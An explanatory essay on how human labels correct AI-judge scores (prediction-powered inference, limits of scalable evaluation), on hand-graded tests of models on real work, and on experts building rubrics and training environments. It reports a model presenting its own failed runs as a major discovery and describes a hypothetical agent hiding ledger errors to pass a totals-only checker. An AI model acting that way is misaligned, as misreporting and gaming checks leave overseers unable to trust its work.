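Wen and colleagues needed the benchmark's existing labels to show that their unsupervised labels were nearly as good. Anyone who trains a system without human labels needs a similar check. A judge or a reward program scores every output, but nobody can tell from the scores alone how often they are wrong, so someone has to check a sample.

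The sample can be far smaller than a training set. The size needed depends on how precise an answer the engineers need and how often the automatic scores differ from people's.

### Correcting an automatic score

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its assistant's replies people would find acceptable. An AI judge scores 100,000 replies and accepts 56% of them. People then score another 400 replies, chosen at random, and accept 200. The judge accepts 224 of the same 400, because it accepts 33 that people rejected and rejects 9 that people accepted. Its acceptance rate on this sample is 6 percentage points too high, so the company should correct its estimate from 56% to 50%.

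Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this kind of correction into a general method. Let $f$ be the automatic score and $Y$ the human one. If $N$ items have only an automatic score and $n$ items have both, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big).$$

This is the average automatic score on the many items plus the average human-minus-automatic difference on the few. The variance of the estimate, which determines its margin of error, is

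$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the automatic scores and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ the variance of the differences. Human labels alone would give $\sigma_Y^2/n$. When $N$ is very large the first term almost disappears, and each human label does the work of $\sigma_Y^2/\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ labels.

In the example, the human scores have a variance of 0.25 and the differences have a variance of about 0.10, so each human label gives as much precision as 2.5 labels used alone. The corrected estimate is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.1 points. With the 400 human labels alone, the margin would be 4.9 points, and the company would need about 1,000 labels to reduce it to 3.1.

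Without the correction, the company would report 56% with a margin of 0.3 points. This figure is 6 points off despite its much smaller margin, and having the judge score another million replies would shrink the margin further without fixing the error.

The idea is older than AI judges. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians know this formula as the difference estimator. Their examples come from fields such as astronomy and ecology, where a model's predictions are easy to produce but careful measurements are scarce.

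### When the judge saves nothing

If the differences also have a variance of 0.25, the automatic scores save no human labels. When people accept half the replies and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the variance of the differences equals the share of replies on which the judge and the people disagree. A judge that agrees with people 75% of the time therefore saves no labels, and a less accurate one increases the number needed. The AI judge in Banerjee and colleagues' study agreed with the researchers about three-quarters of the time on helpfulness.

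To deal with this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply every automatic score by a weight $\lambda$, which their method picks from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, however biased the judge is, and a suitable weight guarantees a variance no higher than that of human labels alone. With very large $N$ and the best weight, each human label does the work of

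$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. The table applies both versions to the balanced case.

| How often the judge agrees with people | Work done by each human label, original method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 65% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The weight keeps the poor judges in the bottom rows from doing harm, but it can't make them valuable. Most of the savings come from judges that agree with people at least nine times in ten.

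The correction also requires the 400 replies the company labels to be a random sample of the replies it wants to know about. If staff mostly label short replies because these are quicker to read, they mostly measure the judge's errors on short replies.

The judge also has to be independent of the sample, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If an engineer rewrites the judge's instructions until its verdicts match people's on those 400 replies, the measured difference shrinks to almost nothing. That is partly because the new instructions fit quirks of this sample, so the correction will be too small for the other 100,000. The engineer can solve this by measuring the difference again on a fresh set of labels.

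Human labels also go out of date. Over-optimisation makes overrated replies more common, so the team has to measure the difference again after each substantial round of training against the judge.

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines skip this correction. They treat the judge's verdicts as correct or adjust them using rules of thumb, such as asking the judge the same question in several ways. The paper's method models how often the judge accepts good replies and how often it accepts bad ones. In the example, the judge accepted 191 of the 200 good replies (95.5%) and 33 of the 200 bad ones (16.5%). If a share $\theta$ of all replies is good, the judge should accept $0.955\,\theta + 0.165\,(1-\theta)$ of them. Setting this equal to the observed 0.56 gives $\theta = 0.5$, the same answer as before. These rates can differ between kinds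 of reply, for example if the judge accepts more bad replies about medicine than about cooking. An extended version of the method estimates the rates separately for each kind.

### How many labels are enough

None of these formulas includes the size of the training set, so checking a system that learned from a billion automatic labels takes no more human labels than checking one that learned from a thousand. The number needed depends on the margin of error, and halving that margin takes four times as many labels.

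| Desired margin of error | Human labels alone | With a judge whose differences have a variance of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | about 380 | about 150 |
| ±3 points | about 1,070 | about 430 |
| ±1 point | about 9,600 | about 3,800 |

A few hundred labels are therefore enough to tell a good system from a bad one, but not to rank two systems that differ by a point. A sample of that size can also miss rare faults entirely. If 1% of replies were dangerous, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time. These figures are also for a single overall average, so a company that wants the same precision for each of ten languages, or for younger and older users separately, needs a full sample for each group.

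### A judge no better than the model

Better judges save more labels, but progress in AI won't make the human sample negligible for the most capable models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correction can reduce the number of human labels by more than about half.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A judge that would also get 90 right marks each answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The judge is most useful if it never errs on the same question as the model. In that case it flags all 10 of the model's errors, but also the 10 correct answers where the judge itself is wrong. Half of its 20 flags are mistaken, so a flagged answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

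The original method saves no labels here, because the scores and the differences both have a variance of 0.09. The best weight is 0.5, which in effect counts every flag as half an error. With that weight, each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. If the judge instead made the same 10 mistakes as the model, it would accept every answer and save no labels.

Repeating the calculation for other levels of accuracy gives the largest possible saving in each case.

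| Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the judge | Most work each human label can do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 4.90 |
| 90% | 99% | 9.90 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.80 |
| 99% | 99% | 1.98 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.35 |

When the judge and the model are equally accurate, the judge multiplies the value of each human label by twice the model's accuracy, which is at most 2. A much better judge can multiply it by five or ten.

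Developers of a small or old model can use a stronger model as the judge, which puts them in the first two rows. Developers of the strongest model have no stronger judge, yet they most need to know how good their model is, since nobody has used anything like it before. The limit matters less where the judge has something the model lacks, such as a reference answer or a set of tests, because even a weak judge can then grade accurately. It matters most for open-ended work, where there is no answer to check against.

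The theorem is about evaluating a model, not training one. A judge that saves few human labels in evaluation may still be a good source of training data if its errors are random. The theorem also assumes that the human labels are correct. That assumption fails on factual questions where the model knows more than the annotator, and more annotators of the same kind would not help.

### Grading real work by hand

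A comparison published by Epoch AI in November 2026 shows that automatic scores can miss shortcomings in a model's work. The group gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

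Those two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced it in *The Epoch Brief*. Someone comparing the models on the index alone would have had no reason to expect a 17-point gap.

The graders found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor judges of such work. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

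*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples from an earlier round of what a grader catches. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a major discovery about what the models could do. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report contained a finding would have passed this work. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but still produced a chart too crowded to read, while Epoch's own designer drew a simple one.

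In that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead, with work that satisfied 65% of rubric items. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may be satisfying the easy items. An employee who submitted any of this work would have been asked to revise it. Averages of this kind overstate the quality of a model's work when its faults are spread out. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently, it averages 90% but meets all ten only 35% of the time.

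The Remote Labor Index avoids this by having human evaluators judge only whether the AI's work on each freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, an older model than those in Epoch's test. That is still low, but up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

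Hand grading does not settle which model is best. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, the reverse of Epoch's order, although they found the model weak at software engineering. Epoch measured how well the models do its own work by its own standards, so its results may be less useful to a law firm than to Epoch.

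Human evaluation is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a study in which experts graded AI models on decisions facing European executives, defends human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that a second panel would produce somewhat different numbers. It also notes that the original experts may no longer be available when a new model comes out, and then the only fair comparison is to run the whole study again.

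### From marking examples to building tasks

The cheapest kind of human label is a quick choice between two replies, which Banerjee and colleagues priced at $1.30. Companies still buy these, but AI judges now do much of the routine work, and the growth is in work that requires professional expertise. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for AI companies, according to *Humans in the machine* (2026), an article on the Turkish news site Bianet.

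What these people produce is mostly something that developers can use again and again.

| Product | What the expert does | How developers reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Lists what a good answer to one task must contain, and how much each point matters | An AI judge applies it to every attempt |
| Software tests | Writes inputs and the outputs a correct program should give | A computer runs them on every attempted program |
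| Practice environment | Helps build a working copy of an office's files and tools, sets a task, and defines what counts as finished | An AI agent attempts the task thousands of times |
| Recorded work | Does the task while software saves the steps or the finished product | A model imitates the steps, or graders use the product for comparison |

An accountant might help build an environment around an invented company, with a year of invoices, a bank statement and a ledger containing three planted errors. The agent's task would be to make the ledger match the bank statement. The accountant would also have to decide how to handle an agent that finds the errors but hides them in a "miscellaneous" account. A checker that only compares the totals would reward this, much as weak software tests reward wrong code.

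That makes the work harder than marking examples. An annotator who compares two replies can read both, but someone writing a rubric or a checker has to anticipate replies that no model has written yet. The audits of SWE-bench show that experienced developers often fail to do this.

Companies pay for expert-built environments despite the expense because models can use each one many times. Suppose an environment takes an expert 20 hours at $150 an hour, or $3,000. The same money would buy about 2,300 preference labels. If models make 100,000 attempts in the environment, the expert's work costs 3 cents per attempt. The cost of recording people's work, including the remote-control sessions that teach robots, can also be spread over many uses, but a recording covers only what the person did.

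Some of this work goes into public benchmarks. SemiAnalysis used 14 specialised data suppliers to make GDPx's 206 tasks. Mercor runs its own leaderboards, with tasks written by its experts in fields such as corporate law and accounting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists a top score of 75.5%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, for office work lasting several hours. Mercor sells training data, so a benchmark that shows the best models falling short also helps advertise its product.

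### Pay and numbers

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026, probably republished from The New York Times). The $4 million figure comes from Mercor, and a large number helps it impress customers and potential recruits. If it pays that much every day, this one broker pays contractors about $1.5 billion a year.

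That averages about $133 per contractor per day. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour and more, but at that rate the average contractor would work less than an hour a day. Either most of them work very little or most earn far less than the top rate, and probably both are true. Brokers have good reason to publicise the top rate because it attracts applicants. Bianet describes a precarious trade in which even highly qualified people are easy to replace, and many of them came to it after a layoff or because they could not find a job in their own field.

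### Two readings of the demand

One reading of this spending is that human judgement is irreplaceable. The companies that buy it own the best AI judges in the world and use them heavily, yet they still pay lawyers, even though using only the AI judges would save them a lot of money. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's limit gives a reason to expect this to last, because each time a new model sets a record, no existing judge can, for a while, cut the cost of grading it by more than half. Brokers favour this reading because it implies a permanent market for their services.

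On the other reading, which suits companies selling automation, the spending is a temporary cost of making work checkable. Wei observed that people can make a task verifiable by preparing an answer key or tests in advance, and much expert work now consists of doing this. Once the accountant's environment exists, the accountant is no longer needed for that task. Kelley writes that the contractors are helping to make their own jobs obsolete. In a small example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

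Total spending can't show whether the cost is temporary or people's judgement is the standard, because it would rise in both cases as long as AI companies keep moving into new professions. It would be more informative to know whether a company buys the same kind of judgement again for each new model, as it should have to if people's judgement is the standard. If the cost is temporary, the company should pay for a given task once and stop when its models do it reliably.

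Both patterns already exist. An AI company can buy an environment for reconciling accounts once, at least until the tax rules change, because the correct answers stay the same. *EuroExec* found that a panel of executives who judge a business plan has to meet again for the next model, because the new model writes a different plan that nobody has judged. This distinction may not reassure the people doing the work, since an AI company can need accountants' judgement for decades without needing the same accountants, or anything like 30,000 of them at once.
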